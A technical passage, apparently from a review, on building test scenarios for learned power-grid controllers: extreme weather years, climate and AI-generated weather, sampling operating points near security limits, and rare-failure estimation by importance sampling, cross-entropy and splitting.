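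They found 41 events, or about one every two years, all between November and February. The events took up about 1% of all hours but accounted for about a third of annual electricity costs. Wind normally supplied about half of Europe's power in that season, but only 15% to 30% during the events, while the cold raised demand. Batteries could help at peak hours but could not last through a whole event. Back-up plants, which in this model were fuel cells running on stored hydrogen, had to supply the rest. The back-up capacity needed ranged from almost nothing in 2019/20 to 77 GW in 1965/66.

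Years were difficult for different reasons. The winter of 1962/63 had months of poor wind and solar output combined with high demand. January 1966 had a short event with the highest net load, meaning load minus wind and solar output. No year in the record had both a harsh winter and an equally severe short event. By the rule of three, 80 years without such a combination give an upper bound on its probability of about 3.7% a year, or once in 27 years. That bound assumes independent years, but the 1960s had several cold, still winters close together.

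The back-up figures don't measure one grid's shortfall, because the model designed a new system for each year, with that year's weather given in advance. A controller test needs a fixed grid and realistic forecasts. Grochowicz and colleagues came closer to this in a separate check, operating each year's system in the weather of the other 79 years. The system designed for the mild winter of 2019/20 did worst. For stress tests, they recommend a few well-chosen years, such as 1962/63 and 1965/66, instead of all 80. This saves computing time, but a tester can't estimate a failure probability from the hardest years alone.

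### Replaying past years in a warmer climate

Climate change makes old weather years less representative. The simplest correction adds a few degrees to recorded temperatures, which changes the load but leaves humidity, cloud and wind as they were.

Jones, Rastogi and colleagues (2023), in *Continental United States climate projections based on thermodynamic modification of historical weather*, used a more consistent method. They added the temperature and moisture changes projected by climate models to a reanalysis, then ran a regional weather model on the result to recalculate the other variables at 12 km resolution. They replayed the weather of 1980 to 2019 eight times, once for each 40-year half of four 80-year warming paths.

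This gives 320 future years but only 40 years of weather patterns. If no hurricane struck a city in the record, one is unlikely to strike it in the replays. Jones and colleagues caution that the method can show how much more intense a known event might become, but not how often such events will happen. Eight versions of one heat wave also tighten a confidence bound much less than eight independent heat waves would.

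### Climate models and large ensembles

A climate model running freely produces its own weather, including sequences that have never occurred. Most global models divide the world into cells of 100 km or more, so researchers have to downscale the output by adding local detail.

European operators now have a shared source of weather data, the Pan-European Climate Database. Dubus and colleagues describe version 4.2, which covers six climate models and four emission pathways up to 2100, with hourly wind and solar output. It doesn't include electricity demand, so a tester has to calculate load from its temperatures. Its developers corrected each weather variable separately and relied on the climate models to keep the variables consistent. Jones and colleagues note that separate corrections can raise doubts about this consistency, although such corrections preserved the correlations between variables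 in some documented cases.

An ensemble increases the number of years by simulating the same climate many times. For its latest grid plan, RTE used three sets of 200 years, one for the present climate and two for the 2050s. The Belgian operator's *Adequacy & Flexibility Study 2026-2036* (Elia, 2024) also builds 200 years under a constant climate. A set of 200 years has an 87% chance of containing a 1-in-100-year event. *Assessing the Probability of Extremely Low Wind Energy Production in Europe* (2023) used a 1,000-year simulation to study low-wind periods lasting weeks or months. In 1,000 years, a 1-in-100-year event occurs ten times on average, close to the 11 occurrences needed to estimate its probability to within a factor of 2.

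Simulating more years reduces the sampling error but not the climate model's own errors. If the model breaks up winter high-pressure systems too early, calm spells will be too short in all 1,000 simulated years. Dubus and colleagues criticise RTE's and Elia's earlier use of climate projections for relying on a single model.

### Steering a climate model toward extremes

Most simulated years have ordinary weather, so a long simulation spends nearly all its computing time on years that a tester doesn't need. Rare-event algorithms run many simulations in parallel, stop those that seem unlikely to reach an extreme and copy those that seem likely to. Each copy gets a smaller weight to keep the probabilities correct. If each of 400 runs starts with a weight of 1/400 and the algorithm replaces one with four copies, each copy has a weight of 1/1,600.

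It is hard to judge which runs are promising. The usual rule favours runs that are already hot, but the current temperature is a weak predictor of a heat wave three weeks away. In *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025) used an AI weather model to forecast how each run would develop. They generated the runs with PlaSim, a fairly simple physics-based climate model, and used the AI model only to choose which ones to copy.

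They looked for week-long heat waves over France and the US Midwest, and compared the results with 50,000 ordinary simulated summers.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| 400 ordinary runs | Accurate for events up to about 1 in 50 years |
| 400 runs, copying those already hot | Wrongly levelled off beyond about 1 in 100 years |
| 400 runs, copying by AI forecast | Accurate up to 1 in 50,000 years |
| 50,000 runs of the AI model alone | Biased even for events of about 1 in 10 years |
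| Extreme-value curve fitted to 400 runs | Range included the right answer but was up to four times as wide |

For 1-in-10,000-year events, the guided method was often over 100 times as efficient as ordinary simulation, but for probabilities over France the gain peaked at a factor of 25 and fell to about 10 for the rarest events. Training the AI model took another 100 years of simulated weather, more than the 400 guided runs combined, which covered only about five weeks each, though the same model was used for both regions.

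Lancelin and colleagues did not examine how well PlaSim's extremes match those of the real atmosphere, and they targeted only temperature. For a grid test, the algorithm would need to favour runs heading for a high net load, and the AI model would have to forecast wind and cloud well enough to identify those runs.

A tester who needs an extreme case but not its probability can search for one directly. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) used a weather model that lets a computer calculate how each small change in the initial weather affects the outcome. They adjusted the initial weather of Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, until the storm turned west like Hurricane Sandy in 2012. The altered storm's central pressure was more than 20 hectopascals lower than Sandy's, and lower pressure generally means a stronger storm. They found similar results for four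 other hurricanes. A search like this can produce storms that result from errors in the weather model, so it would be sensible to rerun the altered storm in a different model.

### NERC's standard for extreme heat and cold

The planning standard TPL-008-1, *Transmission System Planning Performance Requirements for Extreme Temperature Events*, will soon require grid planners in North America to study extreme temperatures at least once every five calendar years. The planners in each zone must use at least 40 years of temperature data to agree on one heat event and one cold event. Each event must be among the 20 most extreme in the zone, ranked by the three-day average of daily maximum or minimum temperature.

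Planners then model the grid during both events, adjusting load, generation, lines and transfers for the temperature. They also build a second version of each case with at least one changed assumption. They simulate the intact grid, the loss of single elements, and the loss of two circuits on the same structure or of a two-pole DC line. If the grid fails in the main version of a case, either intact or after a single loss, they must produce a plan to correct the failure. For double losses, and for all failures in the second version, they have to evaluate possible actions only if the simulation shows instability, uncontrolled separation or a cascade.

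FERC (2025) approved the standard in February 2025, and it is taking effect in stages. A presentation hosted by Texas RE (2025), which enforces reliability standards in Texas, gives the dates. Since 1 April 2026, planners have had to agree on their individual responsibilities. They must choose events and build the cases by 1 April 2028, and the requirements for simulations and corrective plans apply from 1 April 2030. FERC also expects NERC to add projections of future weather to its library of events, which currently relies on 43 years of past data.

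The standard's events may not be very extreme. If the 20 events in a 40-year record are separate, one at least as severe as the mildest occurs about once every two years. The ranking also ignores wind, so it could select three very cold but windy days over a slightly less cold, calm spell that leaves the grid shorter of power. A controller test also needs the hours before and after the peak, since they determine how much energy is left in storage.

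### How generative models produce new series

Statistical and machine-learned models can produce thousands of artificial years quickly. The copula, the oldest of the common methods, describes how variables vary together, separately from the distribution of each one. To fit a copula, a statistician replaces each value with its rank, scaled from 0 for the calmest hour at a site to 1 for the windiest, and models the ranks jointly. To generate data, the model draws a set of ranks and converts them back into wind speeds or loads.

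The choice of copula largely determines how often extremes coincide. Suppose two wind farms follow a Gaussian copula, the most common type, with a correlation of 0.5. When one farm is in its calmest 5% of hours, the other has a 24% chance of being in its own calmest 5%. The chance falls to 13% for the calmest 1% and to 5% for the calmest 0.1%. The model therefore makes deeper calms more local, even if real ones cover the whole region. A Student's t copula keeps a stronger link between extremes.

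A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two neural networks trained against each other. One turns random noise into artificial series, and the other estimates whether a series is real or artificial. Training adjusts the first network to increase the second one's errors. The first network can succeed at this while producing only a few common kinds of week, a fault known as mode collapse.

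A normalizing flow turns noise into data through reversible steps, so it can calculate the probability density of any series x exactly:

log p(x) = log p₀(f(x)) + log |det J(x)|

The function f converts the series back into noise, p₀ is the density of the noise, and J is the matrix of f's derivatives. Training maximises the sum of log p(x) over the recorded series. If the mapping from noise to data stretches distances by at most a fixed factor and the noise is Gaussian, the generated series can't have heavier tails than a Gaussian. The same limit applies to a GAN.

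Diffusion models remove noise step by step. Strnad, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the risk of future Dunkelflaute events for Germany*, trained a close relative with a method called flow matching, which is easier to follow. Each training step takes a recorded sample x₁, random noise x₀ and a random time t between 0 and 1, and mixes them:

xₜ = (1 − t)x₀ + t x₁

The network receives xₜ and t, and predicts the direction v from the noise to the data. Training minimises the average of

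‖v(xₜ, t) − (x₁ − x₀)‖²

Suppose the sample is the standardised wind speeds at two calm sites, −1.5 and −1.3, and the noise is 0.5 and −0.1. At t = 0.5 the mixture is −0.5 and −0.7, and the correct direction is −2.0 and −1.2. If the network predicts −1.6 and −1.0, its error is 0.4² + 0.2² = 0.20, and training adjusts the network to reduce it. To generate a new sample, the program starts with fresh noise and moves it in small steps in the predicted direction until t reaches 1.

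Because the loss is an average, rare weeks have little influence on it. A calm week that happened once in 46 years of data is one of about 2,400. A network that minimised this loss perfectly on a finite record would only reproduce the recorded samples. An imperfect network produces new weeks by smoothing between those samples, but the loss does not measure whether the smoothing is right beyond the most extreme one.

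### Testing calm spells, ramps and correlations

Strnad and colleagues trained their model on six-hourly ERA5 data, then used it to add detail to simulations from five climate models. They count a *Dunkelflaute* ("dark doldrums") when German wind and solar output averages less than 6% of capacity over 48 hours. To test the model, they degraded ERA5, restored the detail and compared maps of the calmest 5% of 48-hour periods in winter with the originals. The maps matched well after bias correction, but without it some regions were too calm. In their projections, the frequency and duration of these events change little this century under either of two emission pathways.

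The calmest 5% of periods occur every winter, so this test is weak evidence about a calm spell expected once in 50 years. The persistence of calm weather matters more for such a rare spell. If each calm hour has a 95% chance of being followed by another, a calm spell has a 0.6% chance of lasting at least 100 hours. If the hourly chance is 98%, that figure rises to 13.5%. Even a model with the right average persistence can underestimate the frequency of long spells if it keeps the hourly chance constant, because the probability of a spell then falls exponentially with its length. *Frequency and duration of low-wind-power events in Germany* cites evidence that the durations of real low-wind spells have heavier tails than that. A tester should therefore compare the longest spells in generated data with those in years the model was not trained on.

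Capturing ramps, which are rapid changes in output, requires hourly or finer data. If a region's wind output falls by 6 GW in one hour, six-hourly data interpolated to hours may show a fall of only 1 GW an hour. A controller could handle the slower fall by adjusting power stations but fail on the real one.

Correlation between sites determines how much their total output varies. For ten equal wind farms, the standard deviation of total output is proportional to √(10 + 90ρ), where ρ is the correlation between each pair. If the true correlation is 0.5 and the model produces 0.3, the standard deviation of the total is 18% too low, even though each farm's series looks realistic on its own.

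*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared three AI weather models with Europe's leading physics-based ensemble forecast on 178 tropical cyclones. The best AI model, FGN, gave better probabilities for a storm's location in about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that could be scored. FGN and the AI model GenCast also reproduced the link between strong wind and low pressure, with rank correlations of −0.83 and −0.84, compared with −0.88 in the reference data. But both underestimated the strongest winds for much of the forecast period.

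This would matter a lot if a tester used such storms to estimate equipment damage, because fragility curves are very sensitive to wind speed. ERA5, on which all three AI models were trained, also underestimates the peak winds of cyclones, so a model that matches its training data can still produce winds that are too weak.

### Training without the strongest storms

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested whether an AI weather model can extrapolate. They removed all samples with a tropical pressure below 988 hPa, roughly all Category 3 to 5 cyclones, from the training data of FourCastNet, an earlier model. They then tested the model on 20 Category 5 storms with pressures below 970 hPa.

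The model trained on all the data forecast these storms fairly well, but made them somewhat too weak. The model trained without strong storms produced forecasts that barely went below 980 hPa. When a forecast began with a storm already stronger than any in its training data, this model predicted that the storm would weaken. A third model, trained with the same number of samples removed but the strong storms kept, did about as well as the full model, so the smaller training set did not cause the poor forecasts.

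All three versions forecast global weather and weaker cyclones about equally well, so the problem did not show up in ordinary scores. A tester who checked a generative model only on typical weeks could miss a similar problem.

The model did better when its training data included similar storms from other regions. Versions trained without strong storms from just one basin, either the western Pacific or the North Atlantic, could still forecast some Category 5 storms there. Strong storms outside the tropics did not help, although their pressures were just as low, because they work by a different mechanism. This suggests that data from other regions can extend a region's weather record if the physics is the same. For example, data from a cold, still week over North America might help a model of Europe, but researchers would have to test this.

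The later success of FGN and GenCast does not contradict these results, because their training data still included the strong storms. Chalumeau and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues in which physics-based models beat AI models on record-breaking weather. Sun and colleagues tested only one model and one kind of extreme, and they acknowledge that some other extremes may be easier to learn from weaker examples. A team could run the same experiment for load, wind and solar power by training a generative model without the winters of 1962/63 and 1965/66 and checking whether it ever produces weeks as severe.

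### Reaching further into the tail

One remedy is to let a physical model supply the extremes. Strnad and colleagues guide their network with climate simulations, so the climate model produces the large-scale calm and the network adds only the detail. Another is to condition a statistical model on the weather pattern. *Using power system modelling outputs to identify weather-induced extreme events* (2023) cites work by Tedesco, Lenkoski, Bloomfield and colleagues, who modelled cold and weak wind over Europe with a Gaussian copula conditioned on winter weather regimes. Either approach helps only if the physical model or the record of weather regimes contains severe enough cases.

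Another option is to give rare samples more weight in training. If one extreme week among 2,400 gets a weight of 100, its share of the loss rises from 0.04% to 4%. The model will then generate such weeks about 100 times too often, so the tester has to correct the probabilities afterwards. Sun and colleagues point out that weighting can't help with events that are missing from the data. They consider it more promising to add strong storms from physics-based models, including storms found by rare-event algorithms. *NWP-based deep learning for tropical cyclone intensity prediction* (2025) likewise uses high-resolution physical simulations as training data.

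A tester can also replace the far end of each variable's distribution with an extreme-value curve. Above a high threshold u, the usual choice is the generalised Pareto distribution:

P(X > u + y, given X > u) = (1 + ξy / σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale and ξ the heaviness of the tail. If σ is 1.5°C, the probability that a heat wave that passes the threshold exceeds it by more than 6°C is 0.03% for ξ = −0.2, 1.8% for ξ close to 0, and 5.3% for ξ = 0.2. A few decades of data often can't distinguish these values of ξ. The curve also gives only the probability of a temperature, so the tester still needs a source of consistent hourly wind, sunshine and load data to go with it.

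## Choosing operating points near the limits of secure operation

A weather year gives the load and the available wind and sunshine, but not the generator settings, which largely determine how close the grid is to its limits when an outage occurs. If a test uses only operating points far from those limits, even a poor controller may pass, because most outages there need no response.

### Why historical records are a poor test set

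Operators redispatch generation or switch lines in advance if an outage on their contingency list would break a limit. As Giraud, Charles and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Dataset Generation Toolbox for Dynamic Security Assessment*, most recorded operating points are therefore stable, and the rare critical ones are missing. A year of five-minute records has 105,120 states. If 0.1% of them were insecure, a program that labelled every state "secure" would be right 99.9% of the time, and most of the 105 insecure states might come from the same two or three afternoons.

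Fitting a statistical model to the records produces more data but doesn't fill this gap. *Using Vine Copulas to Generate Representative System States for Machine Learning* (Konstantelos, Sun and colleagues, 2019) uses system history to generate likely future states. Giraud and colleagues note that such methods have limited ability to produce states outside the historical record.

### Random draws in many dimensions

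Ignoring the records and drawing every generator setting at random from its full range works badly on all but the smallest grids. The 118-bus test grid has 72 settings to choose. If each had an independent 80% chance of being acceptable, all 72 would be acceptable in only about one in 10 million draws (0.8⁷²).

Real constraints are not independent, and the actual odds can be much worse. Venzke, Molzahn and Chatzivasileiadis (2019) proved in *Efficient Creation of Datasets for Data-Driven Power System Applications* that all but about 10⁻¹⁷ of the 118-bus range is infeasible, meaning that it violates a limit or has no power-flow solution. Across their 15 test cases, the median fraction of the range they could not rule out was 7 × 10⁻⁸. A random draw would land in that fraction about once in 14 million attempts, and might still be infeasible.

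Feasible points can also be far from the security boundary. Thams, Venzke and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Database Generation for Data-driven Security Assessment of Power Systems*, checked every combination of generator outputs on a 14-bus grid, in 1 MW steps and for one load profile. They required the grid to survive single line outages with a sufficient damping ratio, which measures how quickly power swings die out:

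ζ = −σ / √(σ² + ω²)

Here σ is the growth rate of the swing and ω its angular frequency. At ζ = 3%, a swing loses about 17% of its size in each cycle, and if ζ is negative, the swing grows. Thams and colleagues put the boundary at 3% and counted points between 2.75% and 3.25% as near it. Only 1,457 of about 2.5 million points (0.06%) fell in that range.

### Sampling toward the boundary

*Efficient Database Generation for Decision Tree Based Power System Security Assessment* (Krishnan, McCalley and colleagues, 2011) proposed a two-stage method. The first stage finds the region around the security boundary, and the second uses importance sampling to draw more points from it. If the region contains 4% of historical states and the tester draws 75% of the sample from it, its share rises almost 19-fold, while the relative likelihood of states within the region stays the same.

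When the method was applied to voltage problems in Brittany, in western France, it produced training data with much less computing than conventional sampling. Decision trees, which classify a state through a series of yes-or-no rules, also did significantly better when trained on this data than on conventional samples.

The difficulty is finding states near the boundary. If 0.06% of states are that close, 4,000 uniform draws will contain two or three of them. The share was higher on the grids that Giraud and colleagues used, at 2.8% with 39 buses and 3.5% with 162. They fitted a normal distribution to the feasible points near the boundary, halved its standard deviations and drew 10,000 more points. On the larger grid, many of the new points clustered around one part of the boundary. The method is prone to this because a normal distribution concentrates samples around a single point, while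 the boundary can surround the whole secure region.

### Discarding infeasible regions and walking to the boundary

Thams and colleagues search for the boundary directly.

1. Spread starting points evenly over the possible generator outputs.
2. For each point, solve a convex relaxation, a simplified problem that accepts every feasible point and some infeasible ones. If the nearest accepted point is R megawatts away, no feasible point can be closer, so discard everything within that distance.
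3. Sample new starting points from what remains. At each one, estimate how a small change in each generator's output would affect the damping ratio after the outage that looks most critical.
4. Step in the direction that brings the damping ratio toward 3% fastest, and shorten the steps as it gets closer.
5. Once near the boundary, check the neighbouring points too, and continue in the smallest steps.
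6. Check the secure and nearly secure points against all the other outages on the list.

They compared this with an importance-sampling method by other researchers, using 20 processor cores for the small grid and 80 for the large one.

| Grid | Method | Near-boundary points found | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-bus | Every combination | 1,457 | 556 minutes |
| 14-bus | Importance sampling | 1,457 | 37 minutes |
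| 14-bus | Discarding and walking | 1,457 | 3.8 minutes |
| 162-bus | Importance sampling | 901 | 35.7 hours |
| 162-bus | Discarding and walking | 183,295 | 37.1 hours |

On the larger grid, the walks found about 200 times as many points in a similar time. These points probably don't contain 200 times as much information, since the method deliberately collects neighbours that differ by a megawatt or so. The final check against all outages took two-thirds of the time. Thams and colleagues also left out a few line outages that no dispatch could make secure, because including them would have left no secure points. A tester might want to put those outages back, since a learned controller can also switch lines or shed load.

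Venzke and colleagues discarded more points at each step by replacing the sphere with a plane. Suppose two generators can together send at most 100 MW over a power line. The point (80, 60) is infeasible, and the nearest feasible point is (60, 40), about 28 MW away. The sphere rules out only the points within 28 MW of (80, 60). The plane through (60, 40), at right angles to the line joining the two points, rules out every combination above 100 MW. This is valid because the relaxation accepts a convex set of points, so none of them can lie beyond the plane.

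After 50 rounds on two test grids, planes had reduced the unclassified space to about 10⁻⁵ of its original size, compared with 10⁻¹ for spheres. Venzke and colleagues then built datasets for grids of up to 500 buses, in which 46.5% of the points were secure on average. The largest took a few hours on a laptop. But only two of the 15 datasets included outages, and those covered just five lines each.

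Giraud and colleagues combined planes with directed walks and published the software in January 2025. Near-boundary points made up 85% of their 39-bus dataset and 79% of their 162-bus dataset, about 30 and 23 times the share in uniform samples. They do not report run times, so the extra computation required is unclear. They simulated no outages, so their boundary marks only where the intact grid becomes infeasible or poorly damped. A grid well inside it could still collapse after losing one line.

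### Using earlier results to choose the next point

The simplest sequential method repeatedly halves the gap between a secure point and an insecure one. If they are 1,000 MW apart, ten simulations locate the boundary to within 1 MW, but only along the line between them.

To cover more of the boundary, a tester can train a classifier on the points simulated so far and next simulate the points on which it is least certain. If q is the estimated probability that a point is secure, a common measure of uncertainty is the entropy

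H = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

The entropy H is 1 when q is 0.5, and falls to 0.29 when q is 0.95. After each batch, the tester retrains the classifier and repeats the process. The classifier may make wrong predictions with high confidence in a region where it has no training data. Entropy is low there, so the method takes no samples that would correct the mistake.

Forcing some samples into unexplored regions reduces this risk. *Split-based sequential sampling for realtime security assessment* (Bugaje, Cremer and Strbac, 2023) presents a method that identifies the largest gap between existing values of any variable and targets its midpoint. An optimiser then finds a feasible operating point close to that target. The method covers far more of the feasible space than historical sampling, but it ignores how loads and generators usually vary together, so many points may be implausible.

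Their later paper, *Generating quality datasets for real-time security assessment* (2023), combines these rare points with likely ones from a copula model and uses entropy to redirect the sampling. On the 118-bus grid, a decision tree trained on the combined data classified rare operating points with 97% accuracy, ahead of two baseline methods by 41% and 20%. This shows that varied training data helps with unusual states, but the accuracy figure doesn't measure how many points were near the boundary.

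### Generated grids and public datasets

In *Operationally Feasible Synthetic Power-Grid Scenarios via Learning the AC-Operable Joint Distribution* (August 2026), Xiao, He and colleagues described a diffusion model that generates both a grid and its load. It first produces the layout and the properties of each bus, then the electrical properties of the lines, and finally a series of loads. For each of four test grids, they trained it on 2,000 variants made by randomly rewiring the grid and slightly changing its lines.

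Training also rewards the model for usable results. Half the reward depends on whether the solver finds an AC power flow solution. The other half is a score that falls from 1 toward 0 as violations of voltage, line and generator limits increase. The table gives the averages for the generated scenarios.

| Test grid | Power flow solved | Limit score | Solved after losing one line |
|---|---|---|---|
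| 14-bus transmission | 98.6% | 0.93 | 76.8% |
| 36-bus distribution | 94.5% | 0.91 | Not tested |
| 118-bus transmission | 92.8% | 0.88 | 68.5% |
| 123-bus distribution | 100% | 0.58 | Not tested |

The low limit score on the 123-bus grid shows that the model therefore does not guarantee a valid state, even when the power flow has a solution. The reward helps, since the share solved on the 14-bus grid fell to 86.5% without it. The outage test checks only whether the power flow still solves, not whether the grid stays within its limits. Even so, almost a third of single-line outages on the 118-bus grids failed it. In Grid2Op, each of these failures would end the run before the controller could respond.

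The model generates a 36-bus scenario in about 0.6 seconds, so it could supply many starting grids for a controller that has to work on more than one layout. But a state well inside the security limits earns the same reward as one just inside them, so the reward does not steer the model toward the boundary. A tester would still have to search for the boundary on each generated grid.

Public datasets are mostly simulated, because utilities do not release real power-flow data. *Constrained Diffusion Models for Synthesizing Representative Power Flow Datasets* (2025) gives this as the reason for creating its own reference data on grids with 5, 24 and 118 buses. It draws each load between 80% and 100% of its nominal value and keeps only feasible solutions. A generator that reproduces this data perfectly will therefore produce no loads above nominal and no infeasible states. *Data Generation for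 Stability Studies of Power Systems* (2025) cites an attempt to use a GAN to recreate rare operating conditions that are underrepresented in real records. Before using a dataset, a tester should check its load range, which outages it includes and how it defines "secure".

### Failure rates on a boundary-heavy test set

A program's score depends on the mix of operating points used to test it. Giraud and colleagues trained a decision tree on uniform samples from the 162-bus grid and measured its F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect classifier and falls with both false alarms and missed dangers. The tree scored 0.98 on other uniform samples, but 0.42 on points with a damping ratio within 0.1 percentage points of the boundary. A tree trained on the directed walks scored 0.99 on the uniform samples and 0.72 on the points near the boundary.

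The same problem affects comparisons between controllers. Suppose 2% of real operating points are near the boundary, but 80% of the 10,000 points in a test set are. The table shows two hypothetical controllers.

| | Controller A | Controller B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate near the boundary | 10% | 5% |
| Failure rate elsewhere | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Failure rate on the test set | 8.0% | 4.1% |
| Failure rate in operation | 0.30% | 0.59% |

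Controller B looks twice as good in the test but would fail twice as often in operation. To correct this, the tester weights each point by its group's share in operation divided by its share in the test set. The weight is 0.02/0.80 = 0.025 near the boundary and 0.98/0.20 = 4.9 elsewhere. Controller A has 800 failures near the boundary and 2 elsewhere, so its corrected failure rate is

(800 × 0.025 + 2 × 4.9) / 10,000 = 0.30%

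The correction makes the result depend heavily on the two failures far from the boundary. The 95% Poisson interval for a count of two is 0.24 to 7.2, so even if the near-boundary rate were known exactly, the overall rate could be anywhere from 0.21% to 0.55%. A tester who wants to know the failure rate in operation should therefore keep many ordinary points in the set.

Reweighting can work well when the tester knows how the points were drawn. *Importance Sampling Based Intelligent Test Set Generation for Validating Operating Rules* (Krishnan and McCalley, 2013) used importance sampling to test rules for preventing voltage collapse in western France. The method estimated the rules' error rates accurately with less computation and found more of the critical conditions in which the rules were vulnerable.

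Directed walks are harder to correct because nobody knows the probability that a walk will visit a given point. Weighting whole groups, as in the example, is accurate only if the points within each group are representative. It is safer to use the walks to locate the boundary region, then draw new test points from that region in proportion to how often they would occur.

### A boundary that moves with the controller

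Thams and colleagues hold generator settings fixed after an outage, as traditional security studies do, so their boundary does not apply to a learned controller. In the earlier four-line example, the grid without control survives the loss of A and B only when the transfer is 440 MW or less. A controller that can redispatch 20 MW before C and D trip raises this limit to 460 MW. This controller would pass every case in a test set that covered only transfers between 430 and 450 MW, because they are all below its limit.

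A controller can also cause failures that would not otherwise happen. At 400 MW the grid would survive the double outage if the controller did nothing, but a controller that mistakenly opened line C would put all 400 MW on D, far above its limit. A test set built around the old boundary would miss this mistake too.

The tester can search for the new boundary by running the walks with the controller in the loop, but this is slower and less reliable. Each step requires a full simulated run, plus more runs to estimate the direction. The outcome also has to be a number, such as the highest line loading, because a pass or fail result doesn't show which direction to move. Even then, the number may jump if the controller opens a line at 449 MW but not at 450, and a method that relies on gradual changes can fail to find the boundary.

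A proof of infeasibility applies to only one network layout, so a point that the tester discarded may become feasible if the controller splits a substation. Retraining the controller also moves the boundary, so the tester has to repeat at least part of the search.

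## Estimating the probability of rare failures with fewer runs

Estimating a failure probability by plain simulation with a relative error of 10% takes about 100 failures. If a controller fails in 1 run in 100,000, that means about 10 million runs, or 116 days on one processor at one second per run. Other methods produce failures more often and correct the estimate for this, much as weighting corrects a test set with too many points near the security boundary. They can reduce the number of runs to tens of thousands or fewer. But they can also give a wrong estimate with a small stated error, so a tester has to know how each method can go wrong.

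### Importance sampling

Let f(x) be the probability of scenario x in the distribution that the tester has specified. Importance sampling draws scenarios from a different distribution, g, in which dangerous ones are more common, and gives each a weight

w(x) = f(x) / g(x)

The estimated failure probability is the total weight of the failed runs divided by the number of runs:

estimate = (1/n) Σ I(xᵢ) w(xᵢ)

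Here I is 1 if the run fails and 0 otherwise. The estimate is correct on average because each scenario appears with probability g(x) and is weighted by f(x)/g(x), and the product of the two is f(x). This requires only that g give some probability to every scenario in which the controller could fail.

The variance of the estimate is

(w₀p − p²) / n

where w₀ is the average weight of a failure when failures occur at their natural frequencies. In plain simulation every weight is 1, so the variance is (p − p²)/n. As Guo, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Towards High-Efficiency Cascading Outage Simulation and Analysis in Power Systems*, point out, importance sampling therefore beats plain simulation only if w₀ is below 1. The ideal g would draw nothing but failures, in their natural proportions. Every weight would then equal p and the variance would be zero, but to build this distribution the tester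 would already have to know p.

An approximation can be good enough. Suppose ten generating units are each out of service 2% of the time, independently, and customers lose power when four or more are out together. The binomial distribution gives the exact probability, 3.05 in 100,000, and plain simulation would need 3.3 million runs for a relative error of 10%. If the tester instead draws each unit's outage with a probability of 0.4, 62% of the runs fail. A run with exactly four units out has a weight of

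(0.02 / 0.4)⁴ × (0.98 / 0.6)⁶ ≈ 0.00012

and 280 runs are enough.

### Tuning with the cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method finds values like 0.4 automatically. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, which mentions its use on aircraft collision avoidance systems, describes the aim as minimising the distance between g and the ideal distribution g*: 

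D = Σ g*(x) ln[g*(x) / g(x)]

For independent outages, the solution is simple. The best outage probability for unit j is the share of failures, counted by weight, in which that unit is out:

vⱼ = Σ I(xᵢ) w(xᵢ) oᵢⱼ / Σ I(xᵢ) w(xᵢ)

where oᵢⱼ is 1 if unit j is out in run i. The formula needs some failures to start from, and at first there are hardly any, so the method begins with an easier target. In the ten-unit example it could work as follows.

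1. Draw 10,000 cases at the natural rate of 2%. Most likely none has four units out, but the worst 1% all have at least two, so count two outages as a failure for now. The formula gives an outage probability of about 0.21.
2. Draw 10,000 new cases with that probability. About 13% have four or more units out, so the real definition of failure is now usable. The formula gives about 0.40.
3. Keep that value and make a fresh set of runs for the estimate itself.

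Singh, Vittal and colleagues (2019), in *Reliability Evaluation of Renewable Generation Integrated Power Grid*, applied the method to a standard test system with 24 buses, 32 generating units and 38 lines. They simulated years of outages until the relative error in the estimated loss-of-load probability fell to 2%.

| Peak load | Loss-of-load probability | Plain simulation | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
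| 3,150 MW | 0.6% | 1,696 years, 6,738 s | 163 years, 1,637 s |
| 2,850 MW | 0.11% | 7,061 years, 17,130 s | 185 years, 1,978 s |
| 2,550 MW | 0.014% | 39,329 years, 65,784 s | 224 years, 2,666 s |

The method saves more simulation when the event is rarer. At the lowest load, it needed 176 times fewer simulated years but only 25 times less computing time, probably because it raises failure rates, so each simulated year contains more outages to evaluate. *Generating Capacity Reliability Evaluation Based on Monte Carlo Simulation and Cross-Entropy Methods* (da Silva, Fernández and Singh, 2010) had earlier tested the method on generating capacity alone, including a model of the system in southern and south-eastern Brazil.

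Distorting many components at once can undo the benefit. If failure does not depend on a component, raising that component's outage probability from u to v only adds noise to the weights, and multiplies the mean squared weight of a failure by

1 + (v − u)² / [v(1 − v)]

Suppose failure depends on three of 1,000 lines, and the tester raises every line's outage probability from 0.1% to 1%. The other 997 lines then multiply the mean squared importance weight by about 3,400, compared with 1.6 if the tester raises the probability to only 0.2%. Consistent with this, *Efficient Assessment of Electricity Distribution Network Adequacy with the Cross-Entropy Method* (Betge, Droste and colleagues, 2020) found importance sampling suitable for estimating rare overloads of equipment that serves few customers. *Improvement of the cross-entropy method in high dimension for failure probability estimation*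 (2020) describes a variant that replaces the yes-or-no definition of failure with a smooth one during tuning, so that near-failures contribute to the tuning.

The formulas above assume that a scenario always has the same outcome. If the simulator or the controller makes random choices, the same scenario may fail in one run and succeed in the next. The ideal g is then proportional to f(x)√s(x), where s(x) is the chance that scenario x fails. A scenario that fails 1% of the time should still appear a tenth as often as an equally likely one that always fails. *Cross-Entropy Based Importance Sampling for Stochastic Simulation Models* (Cao and Choe, 2018) adapts the cross-entropy method to this case and uses it to evaluate the reliability of a wind turbine.

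### Splitting

Splitting works much like the heat-wave sampling described earlier. It leaves the probabilities unchanged and restarts from the runs that come closest to failure.

1. Choose a level function that measures how close the grid is to failure, such as the highest line loading, and a series of rising levels that ends in failure.
2. Start N runs. Stop each one when it reaches the first level, and save its state.
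3. Start N new runs from states picked at random among those saved, each with new random weather and outages, and stop them at the next level.
4. Repeat until runs reach the last level.
5. Multiply the fractions of runs that succeeded at each stage.

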